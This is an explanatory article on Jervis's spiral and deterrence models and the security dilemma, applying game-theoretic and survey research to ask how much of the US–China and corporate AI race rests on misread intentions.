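# Spiral and Deterrence Models of AI Races: How Much of the Race Rests on Misread Intentions

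## What are the spiral model and the deterrence model?

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts of how countries get into arms races and wars that at least one of them wanted to avoid. In the spiral model, two governments that want only to be safe frighten each other into arming. In the deterrence model, one government wants something at the other's expense and pushes harder whenever it meets weakness. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two in 1976, in the third chapter of his book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Much of the Cold War debate over how to treat the Soviet Union was about which model applied. The same debate has come up again over artificial intelligence, as the United States and China, and a few companies, hurry to build more capable systems than their rivals.

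### Why governments cannot be sure of each other

Neighbours who fall out can go to court, but governments have no authority above them to enforce a promise or punish an attack. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common ruler rather than disorder.

John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that groups living side by side without a higher authority have to worry that others will attack, dominate or destroy them. To escape the power of others, they gather power of their own. This makes the others less safe, so they prepare for the worst too, and everyone ends up with more arms but no more safety. Herz called this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. He thought the nuclear standoff of his day was only the extreme form of a predicament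 as old as human society.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described nearly the same thing in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he attributed it to human fear and capacity for evil, while Herz attributed it to the lack of a common ruler. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's ideas, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats ever overcoming their mutual suspicion.

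The dilemma is easiest to see with navies. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain, however, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Before the First World War, British ministers understood that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to conquest, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin. They often overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

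Governments can ask each other what they want, but they cannot rely on the answers. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, recalls that British officials often discussed asking Hitler what he wanted, and that the United States did ask Stalin. An aggressor has every reason to give the same reassuring answer as a peaceful government. Even an honest answer covers only the present, because leaders change their minds, lose office, and cannot bind their successors. A government that is certain of its rival's good intentions today therefore still has to allow for worse ones later, a point that Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, puts near the centre of the problem.

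### The spiral model

The spiral model adds a mistake to the security dilemma. In this model, both sides are security seekers, meaning that each would hold back if it were confident the other would too, but each believes the other's intentions are worse than they are.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's chapter, describes how a spiral develops. One side threatens or punishes the other and expects better behaviour in return. The other side, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force for the aims it already had. The first side concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. This exchange can create hostility that neither side had at the start, and can lead two countries with only minor differences to war.

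Supporters of the spiral model cite 1914 as their example. According to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), Germany built up its navy to dissuade Britain from acting against German interests, but the result was a larger British navy and closer ties between Britain and France. Supporters therefore recommend conciliation, meaning that a government should seek agreement on differences the two sides can bridge, rely less on threats, and make any necessary arms buildup plainly defensive.

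Jervis also calls the spiral model the World War I model, but 1914 may not fit it well. He thinks Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known that it would face Britain, France and Russia together, and he adds that the powers may have read each other's intentions more or less correctly. But evidence that Germany wanted a war does not by itself refute the spiral model. Charles Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that a critic must also show that insecurity was not the reason Germany wanted one.

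A spiral can also occur without any mistake about intentions. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and he separates spirals by cause because different causes need different cures. In one of his types, a state takes measures for its own security knowing that they also threaten others. Correcting its view of the rival's present aims might do little to stop such a spiral.

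### The deterrence model

The rival in the deterrence model is a greedy actor, one that wants gains at the other country's expense even when it is secure. It is not afraid, and it knows that the other country is peaceful. Its hostility comes from its aims, so reassurance does not reduce it.

In the deterrence model, the dangerous mistake is making concessions. A peaceful government gives ground to satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the government finally says it will resist, the rival doesn't believe it, pushes further, and sets off the war that the concessions were meant to prevent. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes count two misperceptions in this story, compared with one in the spiral model. The appeaser first misjudges what its concession will do, and the aggressor then misjudges the appeaser's resolve.

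Supporters of the deterrence model cite the 1930s, especially the Munich conference of 1938, where the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain thought the concession would satisfy Hitler, but Hitler took it as a sign that Britain would not fight. Supporters conclude that a state should refuse such demands, arm itself, and make threats that the other side will believe.

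The 1930s fit the deterrence model's picture of the rival better than its explanation of the war. Jervis argues that war would have come even if both sides had read each other correctly, because each preferred fighting to making the concessions needed for peace. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, while the balance of forces still favoured them. A government that corrects a false belief about its rival may therefore find that it has been arming too little.

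### Why the choice matters

Firmness toward a security seeker feeds the spiral, while conciliation toward a greedy actor invites demands. Sometimes either policy would work, and sometimes neither would. But often, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, one policy succeeds where the other makes things worse, so the outcome depends on judging the rival correctly. Jervis himself thought supporters of the two models disagreed more about the intentions of particular states than about theory. A hawk and a dove could therefore accept both models and still disagree about China.

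An arms buildup may frighten a peaceful rival and make it less peaceful. People often overlook this risk when they treat firmness as the safe choice. As an example, Jervis quotes Richard Perle, who later became a US assistant secretary of defense, describing the views of the senator he then worked for. The senator's position was that the US should build up arms if in doubt about the Soviet Union, because the arms would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was peaceful.

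Observers also can't tell from escalation alone which model applies. The United States and Japan exchanged mounting threats and countermeasures throughout the 1930s, until the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Jervis thinks this escalation mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, even though it looks like a typical spiral from outside. In his view, Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Historians have similarly disagreed about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France blundered into it over a trivial dispute that nobody wanted to fight about. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the start, and that both sides began with small moves only because each expected an easy win.

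The choice between firmness and conciliation depends partly on circumstances. Concessions to a strong rival are riskier because it will credit its own threats rather than the justice of its claim. Concessions are also riskier when they add to the rival's power, since it may then try to take what it could not have taken before. It also matters whether an aggressor knows that it is one. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes give Germany under Wilhelm II as an example of a state that forgot its acts of aggression as soon as it had committed them. Conciliation may be safer toward such a state, because it sincerely believes it is the injured party and will see firmness as an unprovoked attack.

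### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Glaser objects that each model combines two separate facts about a rival, namely whether it is greedy and whether it feels insecure. Separating them gives four kinds of rival, and the models cover two of these.

| | Not greedy | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | Little reason to race | The deterrence model's rival |
| **Insecure** | The spiral model's rival | The case both models miss |

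For Glaser, the important omission is the insecure greedy state, which wants gains and is also afraid. Firmness alone may deter it from pursuing those gains but make it more afraid, while conciliation alone may reassure it but encourage its greed. The two motives can also have a common source. A government may justify seizing territory as self-defence and come to believe its own justification. Or it may feel surrounded by hostile alliances without noticing that they formed in response to its own expansion. Greed and fear also vary in degree, so a mildly greedy but very frightened rival may call for a different policy from a very greedy but mildly frightened one.

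A government that faces such a rival may end up with much the same policy as a government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. Jervis advised uncertain governments to avoid any policy that would fail disastrously if its assumptions were wrong, and to combine credible threats with credible reassurance. He admitted that this was difficult and that neither governments nor academics had fully dealt with the problem.

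Glaser also warns against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory, the general study of how threats dissuade. Deterrence theory largely leaves open how expansionist a rival is and how it will interpret a concession. The deterrence model assumes that the rival is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender is peaceful, and sees concessions as weakness. It also assumes that backing down on one issue damages the defender's credibility on all the others. Someone can reject all of these assumptions about a country and still think that it needs deterring, because even a state with no greed may start a war if it believes that its safety depends on one.

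### What the AI racers are racing for

An AI race is a contest in which states or companies spend more on AI, develop it faster or take more risks with it than they otherwise would, because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The immediate goal is a more capable model, the trained system behind a chatbot or coding agent. The two larger goals are artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Some people expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on all rivals. Training such systems takes enormous amounts of computation, so the racers also compete for advanced chips, data centres and the electricity to run them.

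Armed forces have their own reasons to compete. Chris Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) was an early application of Herz's idea to the United States and China. Meserole noted that militaries build AI into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems rather than using it as a single weapon, and that nobody can yet be sure how a rival will use it or how powerful it will become. In his view, either doubt is enough to sharpen a security dilemma. Both doubts concern what the rival can do. An American planner who knew exactly what Beijing wants today would still have to guess what Chinese systems could do if Beijing's aims changed.

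The racers are two governments and a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Herz's account fits the companies less well than the governments, because companies answer to courts and regulators and compete for customers and investors more than for survival against attack. Still, no company can make the others slow down, and each can tell itself that a less careful rival will win the race.

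Export controls on chips, which Meserole listed among the options open to both countries, have different effects under the two models. If the Chinese government is a security seeker, it sees American controls as an attempt to keep China weak and hurries to build its own chips. If it is greedy, the same controls deny it an asset that would let it take what it cannot take now. A government that is both insecure and greedy would provide some evidence for both sides of the argument.

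Jervis writes in his 2001 essay that in a conflict that rests on mistrust, much of the trouble would have disappeared if each side had been able to see into the other's archives. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that even the most confirmed enemy of Russia in Disraeli's cabinet would have felt reassured on reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Suppose that Washington and Beijing, or the heads of two AI companies, could read each other's private papers and trust what they read. How much of the present race effort would stop? The misperception component of the race is the part that would disappear if beliefs about the rival's intentions were accurate and nothing else changed. It includes effort that rests on reasonable fears, so long as the fears are false. Some racing would surely continue, because one side is greedy, because today's intentions may not last, or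 because the advantage of arriving first is so large that intentions hardly matter (an extreme of what theorists call offense dominance). And if a side that had hoped for a peaceful rival discovered a greedy one, the race would speed up.

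## How can misread intentions alone produce a race?

Two governments that would both prefer to hold back may still race if one of them expects the other to race. Theorists usually show this with the assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. The idea comes from a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755, and many scholars call the game the stag hunt after it. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases a hare gets nothing.

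### The assurance game in numbers

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **A races** | 7 | 4 |

A should hold back if it is sure that B will hold back, because 10 beats 7, and race if it is sure that B will race, because 4 beats 0. When A is unsure, its best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 10*p* to A, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 3*p*. A therefore does at least as well by holding back when 10*p* ≥ 4 + 3*p*, or when *p* is at least 4/7 (about 57%).

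Now suppose the true chance of B holding back is 80%, but A believes it is 40%. A expects 4 from holding back and 5.2 from racing, so it races. If A had known the true chance, it would have expected 8 from holding back and 6.4 from racing, and held back. All of A's race effort therefore belongs to the misperception component. The mistake also hurts B, which gets 0 instead of 10 whenever it holds back.

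An error causes A to race only if it pushes A's confidence in B below the threshold, so a small error can matter more than a large one. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at 60% when it is really 95%, A is off by 35 points and still holds back. If A puts it at 55% when it is really 60%, A is off by only 5 points but races. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from racing alone were 9 instead of 7, A would need to be 80% confident that B will hold back before doing the same.

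Two governments may still race even if each completely trusts the other's aims. If each expects the other to race, racing is the best reply for both, although each knows that the other would rather not. To predict what a rival will do, a government has to know both what the rival wants and what it expects.

### Three ways to be wrong about a rival

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three problems that people often treat as one. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is poor observation of what the rival does. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it currently trusts you. The paper's "misperception" covers only actions, so it is narrower than the misperception component of a race, which covers false beliefs about intentions from any source.

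In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of mistrust, each side is either "normal", with preferences like those in the table, or "bad", in which case it always races. With the payoffs above, a normal side can hold back only if it puts the chance of facing a bad rival at 3/7 (about 43%) or less, which is equivalent to the 4/7 rule. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their analysis is the same whether the frightened side's estimate of this chance is correct or mistaken. An outside observer therefore can't tell from the race alone whether the two countries' fears are justified.

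Fear of a rival often comes from past conflict, but it can also come from overhearing what the rival tells its own people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a study of Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio in the late 2000s, when the stations broadcast nationalist material for Serbian listeners. Croatians within range voted more for extreme nationalist parties and put up more anti-Serbian graffiti.

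Poor observation matters once one side can react to the other. Suppose A moves first and B watches, but B mistakes restraint for racing 10% of the time. Suppose each side also starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the other is bad. If B thinks it has seen A race, either A is bad (20%) or A is a normal country whose restraint B has misread (10% of 80%, or 8%). B therefore raises its estimate of the chance that A is bad from 20% to 20/28, or about 71%, and races in reply.

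Despite this risk, moving in turn usually makes peace easier. A cannot gain by racing first, because B will see it and race too, so A compares restraint with a payoff of 4 rather than a possible 7. If B misreads restraint 10% of the time, A needs to be only 44% confident in B, compared with 57% when they move at the same time. Watching each other helps only if errors are fairly rare, which with these payoffs means that B misreads restraint less than 30% of the time.

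### When each side doubts that the other trusts it

A and B can race even if both are security seekers and each is certain that the other is one. B will hold back only if it trusts A, and A may not know whether B does. If A thinks there is an even chance that B still considers A greedy and will race, A expects 5 from holding back and 5.5 from racing. B may reason the same way about A. Each country is then right about what the other wants but has a mistaken higher-order belief, meaning a belief about what the other side believes.

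Opening the archives might not end the race if each government read the other's private papers in secret. Each would learn that its rival was peaceful, but not that its rival had learned the same about it. They would do better to read the papers openly, so that each knew what the other had read.

One frightened government can also be enough to start a race between two. In one case that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyze, B knows that A is peaceful, but A puts the chance that B is bad above the limit, and B knows this. A races out of fear, and B races too because it expects A to race. Correcting B's view of A would not prevent the race, because that view is already accurate.

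*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that are slightly unsure whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, the same two possibilities Jervis set out in 1978. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Which game they are in depends on whether military technology favours attack or defence, and each country makes its own estimate of this, with a small error.

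A country whose estimate clearly favours attack will race. A country with a slightly better estimate may be certain that mutual restraint would work, but it races too because its rival's estimate may be slightly worse, which would lead the rival to race. A country with a still better estimate can foresee this and also races. The same reasoning applies to every better estimate, so in the model no estimate is good enough to make either country hold back. In the paper's main examples, this happens when a country needs more than 50% confidence in its rival before holding back, as it does with the payoffs used here. If a country needs less than that, the reasoning can stop short of the best estimates, and the countries can cooperate.

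No real leader reasons through an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the series as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions of one another. They also think the model fits 1914 better than the 1930s. The original doubt is about technology rather than anyone's aims, so reading the rival's archives would not settle it.

Talking may not resolve doubts about intentions either. A country that plans to race still wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to sound peaceful. In the paper's main examples, letting one side make an announcement never produces cooperation. Acharya and Ramsay are less sure about two-way talks. They prove that these fail when each side has only two possible messages and the payoff from racing alone is almost as high as the payoff from mutual restraint (above about 9.4 with the payoffs used here). In an earlier model, Sandeep Baliga and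 Tomas Sjöström found that talk can help when each side is unsure how costly the other finds it to arm. When talk fails, a country may still persuade its rival through costly signals, which are acts that a greedy country would be reluctant to take.

### How a buildup can raise fear without any bias

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that spirals can arise without paranoid leaders. Its model assumes that states reason correctly from the evidence they have.

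1. Chance makes each state either greedy or security-seeking. A state knows its own type but not its rival's.
2. Each state privately gathers intelligence about the other. The intelligence is right more often than wrong, but it can be wrong, so some states come to trust their rival and others come to fear it. Neither knows what the other has concluded.
3. Each state decides whether to build up its arms.
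4. Each state looks at what the other did, revises its beliefs and decides whether to attack. Attacking first brings an advantage, because otherwise two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

In the version that produces a spiral, greedy states and frightened security seekers both build. Trusting security seekers don't, which shows that they are harmless. A buildup therefore makes a rival seem more likely to be greedy, even though a frightened security seeker might have ordered it.

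The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Kydd. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is greedy, and that one in four security seekers would be frightened enough to build. If B builds, it is equally likely to be greedy (20%) or a frightened security seeker (a quarter of 80%, also 20%). A's estimate of the chance that B is greedy therefore rises from 20% to 50%, which would be enough to make A race in the assurance game above.

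If every security seeker built arms as a matter of course, A would have learned nothing from the same buildup and would still put the chance of greed at 20%. The spiral depends on some security seekers being frightened enough to build and others not.

A's leaders reasoned correctly from the evidence in this example, but their conclusion may be false. If it is, the effort that follows still belongs to the misperception component, although removing it would take better information about B rather than clearer thinking. Kydd also finds that some security seekers can avoid building to show that they are harmless. Weak states, and states that would suffer most from an arms race or a war, are especially likely to do this.

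### How often would peaceful states end up racing?

Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that tragic spirals between security seekers probably make up a small share of conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. If he is right, most races we observe involve at least one greedy actor, and misperception should usually explain only a small part of them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky agree that this holds when the two sides meet once, but dispute it when the same two sides meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. The result then depends on whether a country knows when its rival has misread it. If both can see each misreading as it happens, A understands why B has turned hostile. A keeps holding back until B reads it correctly, and two normal countries eventually settle into peace.

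But governments rarely know how others have read their actions, such as whether another country sees their military budget as normal or as a provocation. With the same numbers as before (20% initial fear and a 10% error rate), a single private misreading can set off a permanent race. Suppose A holds back in the first round, but B mistakes this for racing. B's fear rises to 71%, so it races in the next round. A doesn't know whether B is bad or is reacting to a misreading, so A's fear rises to 57%, just above the 56% at which it will no longer risk restraint, and A races too. B learns nothing more from this, because even a peaceful A would race by this point, and neither side tries restraint again.

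Rarer errors do not necessarily help. If B misread restraint only 5% of the time, A would have less reason to suspect a misreading and more to suspect greed, so A's fear would rise to 72% instead of 57%.

The outcome changes again if each side remembers only the other's latest move. A country in a long conflict then realises that an old misreading could have started it, so the conflict is weak evidence about its rival, and the country eventually becomes willing to try restraint. With the numbers above, this happens every third round, and the peace lasts until one side misreads the other again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where the Liberals and Conservatives fought one civil war after another from 1851 to 1902 and resumed fighting in the 1940s. In this version, rarer errors make conflicts start less often but last longer, so the share of time that peaceful sides spend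 in conflict never falls to zero.

These results rest on the strong assumption that each side cares only about the current round, so it never holds back just to find out what the rival would do. Governments do sometimes test each other this way, and those that do have a better chance of escaping the trap. In theory, misperception could account for a small or large part of the race, depending on how long the two sides have dealt with each other and how well each knows what the other has seen.

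### The biases Jervis adds

In the models so far, leaders weigh evidence correctly. Jervis argues in *Perception and Misperception* that real leaders often don't, and that many of their errors make a rival look worse than it is.

Leaders tend to see a rival as more unified than it is. They know that their own policy comes out of quarrels between departments, but they treat the other side's actions as parts of a plan. A border clash may reflect a change of strategy in the rival's capital, or a hot-headed lieutenant may have started it on his own. Leaders who overlook the second possibility will see more hostility than there is.

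They also assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious. They reason that a rival who knows they are harmless cannot be arming out of fear, so it must be aggressive. In the illustration of Kydd's model above, A thought that a quarter of security seekers might be frightened enough to build, and B's buildup raised A's fear from 20% to 50%. If A instead thinks that nobody could honestly be afraid of it, the same buildup raises A's fear to 100%.

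The American and Chinese governments have made similar claims about their own conduct over Taiwan. At a conference in Singapore in 2022, according to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, US defense secretary Lloyd Austin said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, but that China's seemed to have. Chinese defense minister Wei Fenghe said that independence forces on the island and outsiders, not the mainland, were changing the status quo. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

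Scholars who study these errors can also make them. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis recalls that Democrats in the Eisenhower years accused the administration of both missing chances to negotiate and neglecting American military strength. He later found both charges questionable and wondered whether loyalty to his party had shaped his early views.

*Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer, argues that the deterrence model is people's intuitive response to a threat, while careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Its evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and a text analysis of Cold War statements by American foreign policy officials. Power may also make people more fearful. In survey experiments in China and the United States, *The Damocles Delusion* found that people told to imagine leading a powerful country saw a neighbour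 seeking nuclear weapons as more threatening than did people told to imagine leading a weaker one.

A government prone to the errors Jervis describes will race in some cases where Kydd's clear-headed states would hold back. Some biases instead lead a government to underestimate a threat, as Chamberlain did with Hitler.

### What happens when people take the other side's view

An obvious remedy is for leaders to recognize how their own actions frighten the rival. The international relations scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler call the ability to do this "security dilemma sensibility", and APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China* applies the term to relations between Washington and Beijing.

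Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the remedy in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to compare how the public in each country saw the other. They looked for security dilemma thinking, in which people regard their own country's actions as defensive and fail to see how those actions look to the other side. They also tested whether prompting respondents to take the other country's perspective changed their policy preferences.

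Respondents in both countries showed evidence of security dilemma thinking, which was more pronounced among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often towards escalation, and the effect depended on what they already believed about the other country. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fear and may want to calm it, while someone who thinks it is greedy will imagine its ambitions and may want to arm against them.

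*Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe's (2026) monograph on American and Chinese habits of thought, warns that using perspective taking to correct misperception carries risks. Trying hard to understand a rival also does not guarantee understanding it. *Effort versus accuracy* points out that working out someone's beliefs, intentions, traits and emotions requires separate mental exercises. A person may guess correctly that Beijing is angry and still be wrong about what it plans to do.

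Perspective taking has worked better in other studies. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* surveyed 6,292 people in three waves about possible agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear weapons. Prompts to take the other country's perspective raised support for cooperation modestly, but only among people with weak ties to a political party. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalysed survey data from China and the United States and reported that perspective taking reduced support for escalation.

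The contrast with the findings of Kertzer, Brutger and Quek may partly reflect the difference in subject. People considering a climate agreement look for a shared gain, and imagining the partner's point of view may help them find it. People considering a military rivalry are more likely to imagine a threat. The preprint doesn't fit this explanation, since it also deals with military escalation, but it needs review before it can count as strong evidence.

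Reminding people of reasons for calm does not seem to work well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to ease the dilemma:

- whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones
- the two countries' economic ties
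- nuclear weapons
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But a sentence or two in a survey is a weak treatment, so the results don't show what years of contact or a verified agreement might do.

### What public samples can show about leaders

The people who answer these surveys do not set military budgets or decide how fast to build AI. Leaders have more experience, better intelligence, and staff who can challenge their first impressions, so one might expect them to make fewer mistakes.

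Available evidence gives this hope limited support. Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their political attitudes come from the makeup of the groups rather than from elites' expertise.

Advisers don't reliably correct a leader's errors. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. In a later experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. A group that begins with the wrong idea of a rival may therefore hold on to it longer than one person would.

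Foreign policy elites can misread even their own public. Kertzer and colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 members of the American foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was.

If ordinary people in both countries overlook how threatening their own side looks, their leaders may well do the same. But a public survey cannot show how afraid a particular leader is, or whether that fear is mistaken. A Chinese official who has read intelligence reports on American AI programmes may judge the threat more accurately than the average respondent, or may have received a false report of the kind that starts the spiral in Kydd's model. To find out, researchers need evidence about the officials themselves, such as their private writings and how they acted when their rival held back.

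## When would a race go on even if intentions were known?

A government could know its rival's true intentions and still decide to race. The part of a race caused by misperception is the racing that would stop if each side had accurate beliefs about the other's intentions while its own payoffs stayed the same. Any racing that continued would have other causes, so learning more about the rival's aims would not end it.

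The test keeps the payoffs as leaders see them, including any mistakes about what racing would bring. A government that overrates a new weapon may still judge its rival's intentions correctly.

### The same mistake in three games

In the assurance game above, A raced because it thought there was a 40% chance that B would hold back, when the true chance was 80%. The table below keeps A's mistake and changes one payoff at a time. The payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing stay at 10 and 4. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

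| | Racing alone pays | Holding back alone pays | Confidence A needs | A believes 40% | A believes 80% (accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 7 | 0 | 57% | Races | Holds back |
| **Winning pays more** | 12 | 0 | No level is enough | Races | Races |
| **Losing costs more** | 7 | −20 | 89% | Races | Races |

When racing alone is worth 12 to A, A prefers it to mutual restraint, which is worth 10. Racing is also better for A if B races, by 4 to 0, so A races whichever choice it expects from B. At the true odds, it expects 10.4 from racing and 8 from holding back. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries have a conflict of interest. A is as wrong about B as it was before, but it would still race if it corrected the error, so the misperception component is zero.

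Beliefs can matter again if the two sides meet repeatedly. Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but a game repeated indefinitely works more like the stag hunt. Suppose each round has a 50% chance of being followed by another. B either always races, or holds back until A races and then races for good. If B is willing to hold back, mutual restraint is worth 20 to A over the whole contest, and racing from the start is worth 16. If B always races, A gets 4 by holding back in the first round and 8 by racing from the start. A should therefore hold back if it is at least 50% sure that B is willing to, and could start a race by wrongly believing that B will always race. This reasoning depends on a next round, and if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, the loser may never get the chance to retaliate.

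If A would lose 20 by holding back alone, it still prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it must be about 89% (24/27) confident that B will hold back before it does the same. At the true probability of 80%, A expects 4 from holding back and 6.4 from racing, so it races even with an accurate view of B.

Here, an accurate belief means knowing the true odds that B will race, but it could also mean knowing for certain what B will do. With certainty, A would hold back in the 80% of cases where B does, even when it would lose 20 by holding back alone. In the original game, certainty would make A race more often, because it would race in the 20% of cases where B does instead of always holding back. But governments can rarely be certain, if only because the rival's leaders may change.

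### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Most races have several causes, and the causes interact. Suppose A's payoff from holding back alone is -20, so A will hold back only if it thinks the other side is at least 89% likely to do the same. A puts that chance at 40%, but it is really 80%. Correcting the belief does not stop A, because 80% is still below 89%. Making A less vulnerable, so that the payoff from holding back alone goes back to 0, lowers the threshold to 57%, but A's mistaken estimate of 40% is still below it. The race stops only if both changes are made. Testing the causes one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither contributed to the race.

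The shares of the race attributed to misread intentions and to vulnerability can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose holding back alone is worth −5 to A, so that A must be at least 75% confident of the other side's restraint before holding back, but A puts the chance of that restraint at 60%. Correcting A's estimate to 80% stops the race. Removing the vulnerability also stops it, because A then needs only 57% confidence. Each cause therefore accounts for the whole race, and a government that wanted to end it could fix whichever was easier.

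A claim that misperception explains some percentage of the AI race makes sense only if the other causes stay as they are. If a treaty or a new technology made both countries less vulnerable, the same false beliefs might account for much more of the racing that remained, or for none of it.

### How much it hurts to be caught out

Jervis lists five changes that would make cooperation more likely. Each side could gain more from mutual restraint, lose less by holding back alone, gain less by racing alone, or lose more from mutual racing. The fifth change, and the only one about beliefs, is that each side could become more confident that the other will cooperate.

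Jervis thinks the danger of being the only one to hold back drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase the hare even if he prefers stag and trusts his partner. Countries are usually less vulnerable than people, so they can often wait to see what a rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of smaller states.

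The American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. They could have agreed completely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme.

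Leaders can also forget that mutual restraint is possible. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out at great expense, but Britain would be no worse off militarily. The memorandum favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. That outcome would have made Russian restraint worth having, so without considering it, Britain would have had little use for better intelligence about Russian intentions.

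### Jervis's four worlds

In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether governments can tell a rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining these two conditions gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous | 2. A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
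| **Preparations look different** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | 4. Doubly stable |

In the first world, a peaceful state needs the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has, so it behaves like an aggressor. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 resembled this world, partly because leaders believed that attack had a large advantage. The second world fits most of history. Offensive and defensive weapons still look alike, but a state can often be safe with fewer arms than its rival and can respond slowly to a possible threat. In the third world, aggressors buy weapons that peaceful states can do without, which gives other states some warning. In the fourth, states have both that warning and the safety of strong defenses.

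Accurate beliefs about intentions probably matter most in the second world, where governments can easily misjudge each other but could hold back at acceptable risk if they judged correctly. In the third and fourth worlds, leaders can infer much of a rival's intentions from its weapons, so they have fewer errors to correct. In the first world, holding back is so dangerous that even a small remaining doubt may justify racing, as it did when the payoff was −20.

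A race might go on even if a government knew that its rival wanted only security. Charles Glaser observes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), his reassessment of Jervis's article, that a state might start a war purely to make itself safer. The government would therefore also have to know that its rival does not fear it, which is another case where higher-order beliefs matter. Whether the rival is afraid may depend on how the government's own forces look to the rival.

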